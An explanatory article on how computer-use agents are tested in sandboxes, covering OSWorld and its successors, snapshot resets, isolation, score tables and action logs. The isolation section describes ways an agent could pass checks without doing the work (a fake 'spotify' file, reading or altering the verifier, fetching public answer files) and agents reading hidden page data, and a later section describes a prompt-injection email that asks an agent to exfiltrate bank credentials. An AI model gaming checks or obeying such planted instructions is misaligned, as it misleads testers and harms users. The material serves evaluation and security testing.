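# Testing computer-use agents in sandboxes: action logs, hidden task structure and step-by-step efficiency scores

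## What a computer-use agent is and how an interactive test works

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer as a person would. It receives a picture of the screen and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Some agents can also run commands in a terminal or call other tools. The agent is built around a large language model that accepts images as well as text. According to *OS Agents*, a survey of the field (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), such a system must be able to make sense of a crowded screen, break a task into parts and revise the plan as results come in, and turn an intention such as "open the Format menu" into a click at a particular pixel. Researchers call this last ability grounding.

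In an interactive test, the agent gets a task in plain language and works on it using a real but disposable computer. The testers then examine the machine to see whether the task got done. This computer, called the sandbox, is usually a virtual machine that the testers can reset to a saved snapshot. The best-known test of this kind is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and the terms below mostly follow its design.

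### One task, followed step by step

One OSWorld task, which the benchmark's maintainers quote in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), is to change the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. A run might go like this (the coordinates are invented):

1. The first screenshot shows the word processor LibreOffice Writer with the document open. The agent issues `click(412, 305)`, which puts the cursor at the start of the first paragraph.
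2. The next screenshot shows the cursor there. The agent holds down Shift and clicks at the end of the second paragraph.
3. Both paragraphs now appear highlighted. The agent clicks the line-spacing button in the toolbar.
4. A short list of spacings has opened. The agent clicks the entry for double spacing.
5. The lines have moved apart on the screen, but the file on the disk still has the old spacing. The agent presses Ctrl+S.

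If the document is in Microsoft Word's format, the fifth action may open a dialog box about file formats, with no sign of it in the earlier screenshots. The agent has to deal with the dialog box and look at the screen again before declaring the task finished.

Each screenshot is an observation, and each click or key combination is an action. An observation followed by an action makes a step, though benchmarks differ on what counts as a step. In OSWorld, an action is a piece of Python code that may contain a loop, so a single step can include one keystroke or fifty. The trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions, along with the agent's written reasoning if the testers keep it. The run ends when the agent issues DONE, issues FAIL to mark the task as impossible, or reaches the maximum number of steps, called the step budget. Xie and colleagues set this budget at 15 steps. Another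 special action, WAIT, lets the agent pause while a program loads.

Two layers of software sit between the model and the machine. The scaffold builds the model's prompt, keeps its memory and turns its output into executable actions. The test runner starts the sandbox, passes observations and actions back and forth, keeps the log and calls the checker. Many authors use "harness" for either layer, so it helps to check which one they mean.

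The checker is the program that determines whether the task was done. In OSWorld, one part of it fetches the relevant evidence from the machine (a saved file, a browser cookie, the text in a window) and another compares it with what the task required. For the spacing task, it would read the line spacing of the first two paragraphs in the saved document. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for their 369 tasks, because a function that checks a spreadsheet can't check whether a cookie was deleted.

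### The same loop in symbols

Xie and colleagues describe a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. It consists of five things, (S, O, A, T, R):

- S is the set of possible states of the machine, meaning everything that is true of it at a given moment.
- O is the set of possible observations, including the instruction.
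- A is the set of available actions.
- T: S × A → S is the transition function, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a given state.
- R: S × A → [0, 1] is the reward function, which in practice is the checker.

At step t the machine is in state sₜ. The agent receives observation oₜ and issues action aₜ, the machine moves to state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and the new state produces observation oₜ₊₁. A run of n steps produces the trajectory (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ). The reward is 0 at every step before the last. At the last step it is 1 for a completed task or a correct FAIL on an impossible task, a fraction for a partly completed task if the checker allows partial credit, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average final reward over all tasks.

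The notation simplifies a little by treating the next state as fixed by the current state and the action. In practice, the same action can have different results. XLANG Lab found that some websites blocked the agent as a robot and that the first launch of LibreOffice took a minute. A probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) would be more accurate. The five-part version also has no symbol for how a state produces an observation, although textbook versions do. Here, that step is taking a screenshot.

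Because the agent sees the computer through that screenshot, it never sees the whole state. The state includes every file on the disk, the contents of the clipboard, programs running in the background, windows hidden behind other windows, spreadsheet rows below the edge of the screen and, for web tasks, whatever is on the remote server. In the spacing example, the screen looks the same after step 4 whether or not the file has been saved. OSWorld can also supply an accessibility tree, a structured text listing of on-screen elements that operating systems maintain for aids such as screen readers. The tree adds names and exact positions, but it too covers only the interface.

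The latest observation is often not enough to choose a good action, so the agent has to draw on the history. In symbols, aₜ depends on (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), not just oₜ. The scaffold determines how much of that history the model receives. Xie and colleagues supplied only the three most recent observations and actions, so the input left out earlier screens. They found that a longer history improved results but made prompts much longer. Longer prompts have not solved the problem. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, which reports on a successor benchmark with far longer tasks, describes agents that repeat earlier work, miss updates and continue to follow outdated plans.

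### Static and interactive tests

Many earlier benchmarks for such agents were collections of recordings, such as Mind2Web, with 2,350 web tasks, and AITW, with about 30,000 instances on Android phones. A person performs each task once while software stores every screen and the action that followed it. In the test, the model receives a stored screen and the instruction and gives the next action, which is compared with the recorded one. The next screen comes from the recording whatever the model answers, so the transition function T is not used.

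A static test needs no sandbox, gives every model identical inputs, and can isolate a single skill. ScreenSpot-Pro, for instance, tests only grounding, the ability to locate a described element on a screenshot. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. On OSWorld 2.0, the interactive successor to OSWorld, they scored 72.6% and 65.7%. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the ScreenSpot-Pro score rose by nearly 16 points while the OSWorld 2.0 score rose by about 7, which suggests that grounding is no longer the main thing limiting these agents.

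A static test does not measure the effect of the agent's own mistakes. Suppose a model picks an acceptable action 95% of the time and can never repair a bad one. It would complete 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, of tasks that take 15 steps, and 21% of those that take 30. Real agents repair some of their errors, by pressing undo or closing a window they opened by mistake, so the true figure could be much higher. A recording cannot be used to measure how much higher, because it contains only the screens that a competent person produced and not those that would have followed the model's errors.

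Xie and colleagues also object that comparing an agent's actions with a recording assumes one correct solution and penalizes all others. An agent that correctly sets double spacing through the Format menu would be marked down if the person in the recording used the toolbar. An interactive test accepts either method because the checker examines only the final state of the machine.

Because the test ignores how the agent reached its result, a failed run does not show whether the agent misread the screen, planned badly, narrowly missed a button or ran out of steps. A successful run may have used a route the test's designers did not have in mind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended mouse and menu work. A high score is therefore good evidence that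 an agent can get things done on a computer, but weaker evidence that it can use a graphical interface. Interactive tests are also slower to run and need upkeep. A full evaluation took XLANG Lab more than ten hours before it moved to running up to 50 machines at once in the cloud, and the lab has had to repair tasks whose websites had changed.

### OSWorld and the rise of its scores

Before 2024, interactive benchmarks existed mainly for web browsing and coding, in simplified environments. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which extends OSWorld's framework to Windows, credits OSWorld and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld as the first tests built around a real operating system. OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu Linux and cover a browser, email, office programs, an image editor, a code editor and combinations of these. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours making the tasks. In the first results,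 GPT-4 did best, completing 12.24% of tasks using the accessibility tree, and no model working from screenshots alone completed more than 5.8%. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before completed 72.36%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task.

In July 2025 XLANG Lab reissued the benchmark as OSWorld-Verified, after working through about 300 reported problems. Steel.dev tracks the scores that developers have since reported for their own systems, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results that XLANG Lab has verified.

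| Date | System | Score | Step budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 15 | Xie and colleagues |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 32.6% | 50 | Steel.dev |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 | Yutori |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | not given | Steel.dev |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 100 | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 | Yutori |
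| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | Yutori |

The later rows match the laboratories' own documents. R&D World (2026) collected OSWorld-Verified scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's launch materials report 78.7% for GPT-5.5. The 90.2% score is from an agentic framework, which XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page defines as one or more models arranged in a structured workflow, often with one model to plan and another to find the coordinates.

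The improvement is real, but the rows are not strictly comparable. The first two predate the repairs, and the step limits differ, which can change scores a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% with 15 steps and 23.0% with 100. The human figure comes from the unrepaired tasks and from people new to the software, so it is a poor estimate of how an experienced office worker would score.

By autumn 2026, the newest models' launch tables no longer included OSWorld-Verified. It is missing from OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra and from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model released that November. Both companies report versions of OSWorld 2.0 instead. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the original's short, narrow tasks with complete professional workflows. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks have a default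 budget of 500 steps and an average of about 27 checkpoints, each worth part of the score. On version 2.1, Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Those are partial scores from the subset of tasks that run without internet access. A partial score is the average share of checkpoints met, and it can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% without completing a single task.

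### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Checkpoints give more detail about the result, but hardly any about the path to it. Two agents might both pass the spacing task, one of them in six steps. The other opens three wrong menus, doubles the spacing of the whole document, undoes that, and closes an unrelated program, losing the unsaved work in it, before finding the right command. If the checker reads only the line spacing of two paragraphs, both runs score 1.

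Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, and the correct response to them is FAIL. An agent with no skill would therefore score 30/369, or 8.1%, by issuing FAIL as its first action on every task. That score is higher than those of 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input format in the original experiments.

The score also leaves out running time. In OpenAI's simulations of running time on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Someone paying or waiting for the work would care about that difference at least as much as about the 7-point gap in their scores. A final pass or fail doesn't show what steps the agent took, what resources it used, or whether each action made sense given what was on the screen at the time. Can a reviewer determine these things from the record of the run, and how reliably?

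## How the sandbox is built, reset and isolated

The record of a run is hard to interpret unless the reviewer knows what state the machine was in when the agent started. If one agent finds its document open while another finds a crash-recovery dialog from an earlier run, the second will need more steps for reasons unrelated to its ability. Testers therefore start each run from the same saved machine state and discard the machine afterwards, along with any changes the agent made.

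### One run in OSWorld

Testers call the saved machine a snapshot. It holds the complete state of a virtual machine at one moment, and they can restore it as often as they like. Each OSWorld task has a configuration file that lists what has to happen before and after the agent works. Ecosyste.ms hosts a copy of OSWorld's introductory documentation with a very small example, for a user who wants to install the music program Spotify. The file has three main parts:

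- the instruction, which the agent receives as text
- the setup actions, in this case a mouse click in the middle of the screen and a half-second wait
- the evaluator, which gives a command to run on the machine afterwards (`which spotify`, which prints the location of an installed program) and a rule for the output: it must contain "spotify" and must not contain "not found"

Most tasks need more preparation. Xie and colleagues describe a sequence in which the test runner works from a host computer and controls a virtual machine on it:

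1. The runner reads the configuration file, starts the virtual machine and reverts it to the snapshot that the file names.
2. It downloads the task's files to the host and copies them into the virtual machine over a local network connection.
3. It opens the right programs, files or browser tabs and arranges the windows. For one presentation it also pages forward to the fifth slide.
4. The agent works on the task.
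5. When the agent stops, the runner may save files, bring a window to the front or reopen a program, so that the evidence is where the checker will look for it.
6. It copies the evidence to the host and runs the checker there.
7. The next run begins with another reset, which erases whatever the agent left behind.

Step 3 is there because people often want help in the middle of their work, with several programs already open. Storing a separate snapshot for each task would make steps 2 and 3 unnecessary. Xie and colleagues decided against this because every snapshot also stores a lot of irrelevant hardware state, which would cost gigabytes per task. Setup commands take up almost no space, but they have to work correctly every time, and in OSWorld they sometimes didn't. (A snapshot taken partway through a run has another use: testers can try different actions from the same point.)

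Step 5 can make a test more lenient. In the double-spacing example, an agent that never pressed Ctrl+S would still pass if the runner saved the document for it.

### The same run in OpenComputer

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. It defines a task as τ = (x, e, c), where x is the instruction, e is the procedure that builds the starting state and c is the set of checks. The starting state s₀ is drawn from e, written s₀ ~ e.

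The runner creates a fresh sandbox and uploads the task's files and a verifier, which is a program that can query the application's internal state. It then launches the application and runs the usual loop of screenshots and actions, logging each one and the agent's reasoning. When the agent stops or reaches its step limit, the runner tries to save the work in applications where unsaved work would be lost. Finally, it runs the checks inside the sandbox. The score is the share of checks that pass, R = N_pass / N_total.

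OpenComputer differs from OSWorld mainly in running its verifier inside the sandbox, where it can read an application's databases or query the running program directly. OSWorld's checker runs on the host, so Xie and colleagues had to give it access to the applications. They opened debugging ports in Chrome and the VLC media player, wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code, and used a forwarding tool to connect a browser-control program on the host to Chrome in the virtual machine. OpenComputer avoids some of that work, but its verifier is on the same machine as the agent for the whole run.

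### Virtual machine or container

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A container uses fewer resources because it separates a set of programs and files from the rest of the machine but shares that machine's kernel. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines because these can run Windows, macOS or Linux on different kinds of processors. Virtual machines also provide stronger isolation, since a flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape its container.

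Virtual machines need more memory and processing power. XLANG Lab first distributed OSWorld as files for VMware, a commercial virtual-machine program, and found that it used too much of a personal computer's resources. In summer 2024 the lab began running QEMU, an open-source alternative, inside Docker containers. Each environment was still a full virtual machine, but a single server could run 8 or even 16 at once. OSWorld's documentation now describes a command-line option for choosing between VMware and Docker. Wei and colleagues also use Docker for local runs and support several cloud services for larger ones.

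Starting a fresh machine for every run doesn't have to take long. Daytona, a company that sells cloud sandboxes, reports that its service created a Windows sandbox from a snapshot in 10.5 seconds and had the desktop ready 32 seconds after the request. At that speed, starting a sandbox for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks would take more than three hours one after another, or about four minutes spread across 50 machines.

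Testers must also decide where to run the agent's own software. *VISUALSKILL* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026), a study of illustrated software guides for agents, used two containers. The desktop container held the application, a virtual display and the checker. The other held Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent program, and connected to the desktop over an HTTP bridge, a web connection that forwards each click or keystroke. Scoring and step counting took place on the desktop side, and the desktop container was reset to a clean snapshot before each task.

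Keeping the agent and the desktop in separate containers matters because Claude Code has tools for reading and writing files. In a single container, the agent could use them to open the application's documents or the checker without going through the interface. With two containers, the tools reach only the agent's side, where the task folder and the guides are read-only, and the agent has to work on the desktop through eleven permitted operations, such as clicking, typing and taking a screenshot. But the testers have to maintain a second container, and the network link between the two can fail. If the desktop has a terminal, the agent can also still bypass the application's interface by opening the terminal with the mouse and typing commands there.

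### Live websites or copies

Restoring a snapshot resets the machine but not the websites it connects to. If we write the state s as (m, w), where m is the state of the machine and w is the state of everything it can reach, a reset returns m to its starting value m₀ and leaves w unchanged.

According to OSWorld's documentation, its Google Drive tasks need a real Google account, and conflicts can arise when environments reset or score their results. Reverting the virtual machine does not remove a file that an earlier run left in Google Drive. Xie and colleagues write on their project page that eight of these tasks can fail during setup because of a changed IP address or a network restriction. Testers may leave out the eight if they report doing so. An agent that completed 325 tasks, none of them among the eight, would score 88.1% out of all 369 tasks and 90.0% out of the remaining 361.

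*OSWorld 2.0* moves much of w under the testers' control by having them host 31 websites, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat. Each site stores its data as structured text. Before a run, the runner writes in the starting state, such as an inbox with particular messages, and afterwards the checker reads the final state. A browser cookie identifies each run, so several agents can use one site at once without seeing each other's changes. Most of the copies have new names (Gmail becomes MailHub and Slack becomes TeamChat), partly to keep an agent that closes a tab from looking for the real service.

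Someone has to build and maintain all these sites, and an agent's success on MailHub does not show that it can handle Gmail's login checks or a recent redesign. *OSWorld 2.0* also lets agents search and browse the open web. Its runner sends web traffic through a residential proxy, a relay that makes requests appear to come from a home connection, so websites are less likely to block them.

### Open, filtered or no network

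An open internet connection lets the agent look up whatever it needs, but it also lets the agent reach machines unrelated to the task. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a platform where people compare two agents' attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets a new virtual machine with a filtered connection that allows outgoing traffic only to public addresses.

The filter blocks private address ranges, which organizations use for machines on their internal networks. It blocks them both at the resolver, which turns a name like example.com into a numeric address, and at the proxy that requests pass through. A block at the resolver alone would not stop an agent that typed in the numeric address. The two machines receive identical instructions, files, tools and time limits, and share nothing that either agent can change. Kovuru and Jannu state that none of their numbers come from measuring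 a deployed system, so these rules are an untested design.

Cutting off the network entirely, as in the subset of tasks behind Anthropic's OSWorld 2.0 scores, removes w from the problem but rules out any task that needs the web.

### What isolation protects

Isolation protects the outside world from the agent. In one *OSWorld 2.0* case, an agent pushed a project containing a secret key to the code-hosting site GitLab. The mistake did no harm because the benchmark's testers plant fake keys to detect such leaks and ran the GitLab site themselves. Another agent noticed that the machine had only about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. A reset repairs that kind of damage, but it can't recall an email sent from a real account.

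The sandbox also needs some protection from the outside world. OSWorld's local machines use the password "password". Strangers may be able to reach the cloud machines, so Xie and colleagues gave those a longer default password to prevent attacks on weak ones, but their public project page lists both passwords.

Protecting the checker and the answers from the agent is harder. Some OSWorld tasks require the agent to know the administrator password, which lets it change almost anything inside the virtual machine. Running the checker on the host prevents the agent from tampering with the comparison, but the evidence still comes from a machine the agent controls. In the Spotify task, an agent could pass by creating an empty executable file named `spotify`. OpenComputer's verifier is more exposed, because an agent with a terminal might find it and read or alter it.

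XLANG Lab moved OSWorld's files, including the reference files that checkers use, to the public hosting site Hugging Face. An agent with open internet access could in principle download the answers in them, even if the testers had isolated its machine well.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each read hidden browser data in 14 of 108 tasks. Hidden page data can be a quick way to find out what a form contains, so reading it isn't necessarily cheating. But testers can't rely on an agent overlooking an answer they have left within reach.

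### The OSWorld-Verified repair

Before OSWorld's release in April 2024, its creators spent more than 400 working hours on four rounds of checks. Over the following 15 months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and other users reported more than 300 problems. XLANG Lab needed about ten people and two months to fix them. The problems ranged well beyond software bugs:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
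| Changed websites | Apple's product-comparison page changed its address format | Updated checkers, some of which now accept approximate address matches |
| Blocked access | Sites demanded proof that the visitor was human or refused the machine's IP address | Proxies, or a similar site in place of the original |
| Passing time | Reservation dates became unavailable | Booking windows of at least eight months instead of four |
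| Unclear instructions | "Fill all blank cells" did not specify a range | Clearer wording, or several accepted answers |
| Overly strict checkers | The double-spacing checker did not allow for both treatments of the empty line between the paragraphs | Full marks for either treatment |
| Unreliable setup | Commands ran before a program had finished loading | A wait until each file is open |

The setup problems were especially unfair to agents. One task asks the agent to insert a picture at the cursor in a document. The setup script moves the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down arrow eight times, with a hundredth of a second between presses. This works only if LibreOffice Writer has already opened the document with the cursor on the first line. If the program is still loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else, and an agent that follows the instruction puts the picture in the wrong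 place.

XLANG Lab changed checkers rather than tasks wherever it could, to keep the new scores close to the old scale. But it repaired websites, instructions, checkers and machines together, so a change in an agent's score between the two versions can't be traced to any one of these repairs. An audit in 2026 found tasks that were still broken.

The lab moved the evaluation to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, at the same time. The move followed Windows Agent Arena, which had cut a full evaluation from more than ten hours to 20 minutes by running tasks in parallel. A full OSWorld evaluation now takes under an hour with up to 50 environments running at once, according to the benchmark's project page.

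XLANG Lab made the move partly for speed and partly because it found that results could depend on how fast each tester's own computer was. Renting the same type of cloud machine removes much of that difference. At first, however, LibreOffice took a minute to open because AWS copies parts of a stored disk only when a program first needs them. To reduce this delay, the lab cut the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusted the disk's speed settings.

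### Why identical starts still give different runs

Two runs from the same snapshot can differ even if the agent makes the same choices, partly because of timing. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the runner waits three seconds after each action. If a page takes four seconds to load, the next screenshot may show it half-loaded, and the agent may click a button again even though the first click worked.

The date also causes problems. "Next Friday" is a different day each week, and a login saved in the snapshot may have expired by the time someone restores it. Live pages change too. For some tasks, such as finding a researcher's citation count, Xie and colleagues have the checker look up the current value at scoring time. This keeps the answer current, but if the count changes between the agent's visit and the checker's, a correct answer fails. The model's randomness adds more variation, even on a stable machine.

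These problems remain common in newer tests. For *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labeled runs by four models, and people verified the labels. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs were labeled as having a possible mismatch between the intended or visible state and the state that the environment or scoring process recorded. The label covers scoring faults as well as expired sessions, faulty resets and missing files, and it requires only that a mismatch plausibly contributed to the failure. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the sandbox itself caused the failure.

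One partial remedy is to fix the seed, the starting number for a program's random choices. A setup script that invents names and amounts for a spreadsheet then produces the same ones every time, so the draw s₀ ~ e always gives the same state. The seed doesn't affect how fast a page loads or what a live website shows. Testers can prevent content from changing by using frozen, self-hosted sites, but these have the drawback described above.

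Pinning software versions prevents updates from altering the test. Wei and colleagues describe a verifier that didn't match the installed version of the image program darktable. It looked for photo tags in a database called `library.db`, but that version kept the tag definitions in `data.db`. An agent that had imported, tagged and rated three photographs met all ten checks, but the verifier marked four of them as failed.

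*OSWorld 2.0* uses a file called a release manifest to fix the versions of the tasks, the websites, the OSWorld code and the machine image for each cloud provider. When the maintainers correct something, they publish a new manifest and leave the old one unchanged, and they consider scores comparable only within a single release. Each run records its release, image and provider, so a reviewer can tell an official result from one produced on a modified copy.

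## What the action log records and what can be read from it

After the testers discard the sandbox, only the score and the log remain. If an agent scored 0, the log can show whether it never found the right menu or did everything except save the file.

### One log entry

Benchmarks differ in how much they log. Wei and colleagues log the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots in OpenComputer. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask for these and also for the input and output of every tool, timestamps, and changes in the state of the machine. The table below shows an invented log entry with all of these fields, for the moment in the double-spacing task when the agent presses Ctrl+S.

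| Field | Invented value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 0412, step 5 | Where in the run did this happen? |
| Author | Agent | Who produced the action? |
| Time | First screenshot 10:14:07.2, action 10:14:15.9, second screenshot 10:14:19.0 | How long did the model take, and how long did the screen have to settle? |
| Screenshot before | Two paragraphs with double spacing | What could the agent see? |
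| Written reasoning | "Both paragraphs now have double spacing. I will save the file." | What aim did the agent state? |
| Action | `hotkey('ctrl', 's')` | What input did the machine get? |
| Tool output | No error | Did the command run? |
| Screenshot after | A dialog box asking which file format to use | What changed on the screen? |
| Tokens | 9,840 in, 212 out | How much text and image data did the model read, and how much text did it write? |
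| Cost | $0.028 | What did the step cost? |
| Change in machine state | None: `report.docx` has its old contents | What changed on the machine? |

(Tokens are the small units, often fragments of words, in which language models process text.)

The file has not been saved, although the reasoning and the action alone suggest that it has. "No error" means only that the keypress reached the machine. The second screenshot shows an unanswered dialog box, and the last row shows that the document on the disk still has its old spacing. If the agent issued DONE at this point, the checker would rightly fail the run, and a reviewer without the last few fields would have trouble seeing why.

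Screenshots take up most of the space in an action log. For *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent whole trajectories to a language model for judging. A single request could hold hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 MB, which gives testers a reason to drop the images and keep the text.

### The agent's side and the system's side

Most of the entry records what the model received, what it wrote and what it asked the machine to do. What the model received can differ from what was on the screen, because the scaffold leaves out older screenshots and may shrink the current one. In the VISUALSKILL study, Jiang and colleagues used software that shrinks each screenshot to at most about 1.15 million pixels. The model chooses where to click on the small image, and a server converts that position to the full screen. On a 1920 × 1080 display, a click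 at (600, 400) on the small image would land at about (806, 537). A reviewer who plotted the model's coordinates on a full-size screenshot would see a miss where the agent had hit its target, so the log should include both pairs of coordinates.

The system's side is what the machine did in response to the agent's actions. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agent security, combines the two sides in one record. It writes a trajectory as Ψ = (ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₙ), where each event ξᵢ is a user request, a tool call, a tool result or an agent reply. Each tool call is stored with what the sandbox recorded: processes started, files opened or changed, network connections and other changes of state.

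In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about a holiday. The email contains a hidden instruction to read bank credentials from a file called `key.txt`, look up recent transactions and send them to an outside address. An agent could obey the hidden instruction and still reply with a good summary. The tool calls would show the attempt, and the file and network events would show whether it succeeded.

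System events matter even more when a tool does something its user did not ask for. AgentCanary has 110 tasks with a poisoned skill, an add-on that contains harmful code and may also do useful work. Suppose an agent uses such an add-on to convert a document, and the add-on also copies a password file to a remote server. The agent gets the converted document back, and the conversation and screenshots look normal. The evidence of the copying is in the file and network events. System events also help when a safeguard blocks an agent's destructive command, because the tool call looks like damage but the system record shows that nothing changed.

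These records are harder to interpret on a desktop than in a terminal. A browser constantly opens connections and writes files without instruction from the agent, so a reviewer often has to use timing to link an event to a click. The network record may show a connection to a webmail site but not the message the agent sent, because the traffic is encrypted.

The "author" field matters when something other than the agent writes to the log. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a shared testing system called HAL. They used it for 21,730 runs and published the logs. The tasks involve web browsing, coding, science and customer service rather than whole desktops, but the logging works in much the same way. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, later compared HAL's stored records with the raw model outputs for TAU-bench Airline,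 a test in which an agent changes flight bookings.

That benchmark's grader works out the correct result by running a reference solution through the same software environment as the agent. The environment adds every action to one list, whether it came from the agent or the grader. Liu found the grader's actions recorded as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls at all, but the record contained the complete correct solution. The extra actions usually come at the end but sometimes sit in the middle, so cutting off the end is not enough to remove them all. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and posted a warning, but they have not changed the archived logs.

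### What counts as a step

An OSWorld action can be a whole script, so one agent could carry out the spacing task in five turns with one input each, while another could send all five inputs in a single turn. The first agent takes five steps and the second takes one if each turn is a step, but both take five if each input is a step. Sending a script saves model calls, but the agent cannot look at the screen between inputs, so if the third click opens the wrong menu, the remaining inputs still run.

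Results from OSWorld-Pro show how misleading a bare step count can be:

| Model | Steps per task | Output tokens per task | Output tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 42.2 | 125,871 | about 2,980 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.0 | 23,493 | about 310 |

Kimi K3 took far fewer steps per task than Claude Opus 5 but wrote more than five times as much text. Wang and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3 may put more actions into each step, which takes more text, much of it reasoning. Counting the separate inputs in the logs would test this. Kimi K3 completed every feasible part of the work in only 39.3% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 5, so some of Kimi K3's short runs may have ended early.

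Jiang and colleagues count only the types of action that can change the desktop: clicks, drags, typing, key presses and scrolling. Taking a screenshot, checking the cursor's position and looking something up in the software guide do not count. They chose this rule so that an agent would not have to give up actions to consult the guide. A click on an empty part of the window still counts as a step, because the rule depends on the type of action and not on its effect.

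In one run by Jiang and colleagues, the agent used up its budget of 80 steps, but the log's numbering reaches at least 153. Near the end, the agent took eight logged actions to apply a heading style that needs only two clicks. The researchers count about six wasted actions per heading, or 18 over three headings, and compare that with the 80-step budget. But two of the eight actions were screenshots, which don't use up steps under their own rule. So about four wasted actions per heading, or 12 in all, counted toward the budget.

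Step count is also a poor measure of how long a task takes. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 31.5 steps at 20.8 seconds each, and the small model EvoCUA-8B averaged 67.0 steps at 9.7 seconds. Multiplying the averages gives about 11 minutes per task for both.

Liu found that HAL had counted some costs twice. A single request to a model can pass through two layers of software that each log the same token use, and HAL added both entries. In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, the reported usage was exactly double the true figure, and in 46 it was correct. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Both are believable prices for 50 airline tasks, so nobody could have spotted the mistake from the total alone.

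A reviewer can apply any of these counting rules later if the log keeps each input and each model response as a separate entry with an identifier. Testers who keep only the total number of turns lose the number of inputs.

### What happens when the screenshots are missing

Dong and colleagues measured how much a log's contents affect the conclusions drawn from it. They gave two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, the logs of 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. Each judge decided whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected a good result, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell. The judges first received the reasoning, actions and screenshots, then only the reasoning and actions.

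| | With screenshots | Without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Checker errors found by GPT-5.5 | 14 | 8 |
| Checker errors found by Claude Sonnet | 10 | 6 |
| Agreement between the judges (κ) | 0.71 | 0.60 |

(The statistic κ, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. Some of these changes could be noise, since a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. But noise alone should add checker errors as well as remove them, and both judges found about 40% fewer checker errors.

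This is probably because an action such as `click(640, 412)` means very little without the screenshot. Without screenshots, the judge has to rely on the agent's own description of the screen. If the agent writes that it applied a filter and the checker reports a failure, the judge cannot independently tell which is right. The audit therefore needed logs with screenshots to estimate that about 15% of the failure verdicts were wrong. Even with them, five of the 150 cases remained unclear.

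### Replaying a run

A reviewer can replay a run by stepping through its screenshots and actions in order. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people used such a replay tool to label 104 of the runs, without seeing the LLM judges' answers or each other's. The groups agreed on 85.6% of the verdicts. The 104 runs were probably harder than average, because they included every run on which the LLM judges had disagreed. Kovuru and Jannu also use replays in their design for CoArena, where people watch replays of two agents without knowing which is which.

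The other kind of replay sends the recorded actions to a fresh copy of the environment. This can recover information missing from the log, such as the contents of a file halfway through the run, but only if the machine responds as it did the first time. A small difference in timing or layout can make a recorded click hit the wrong thing.

Liu used this method to check HAL's airline records. In cases where the reference solution involved at least two substantive actions, replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded score 70% of the time. This rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

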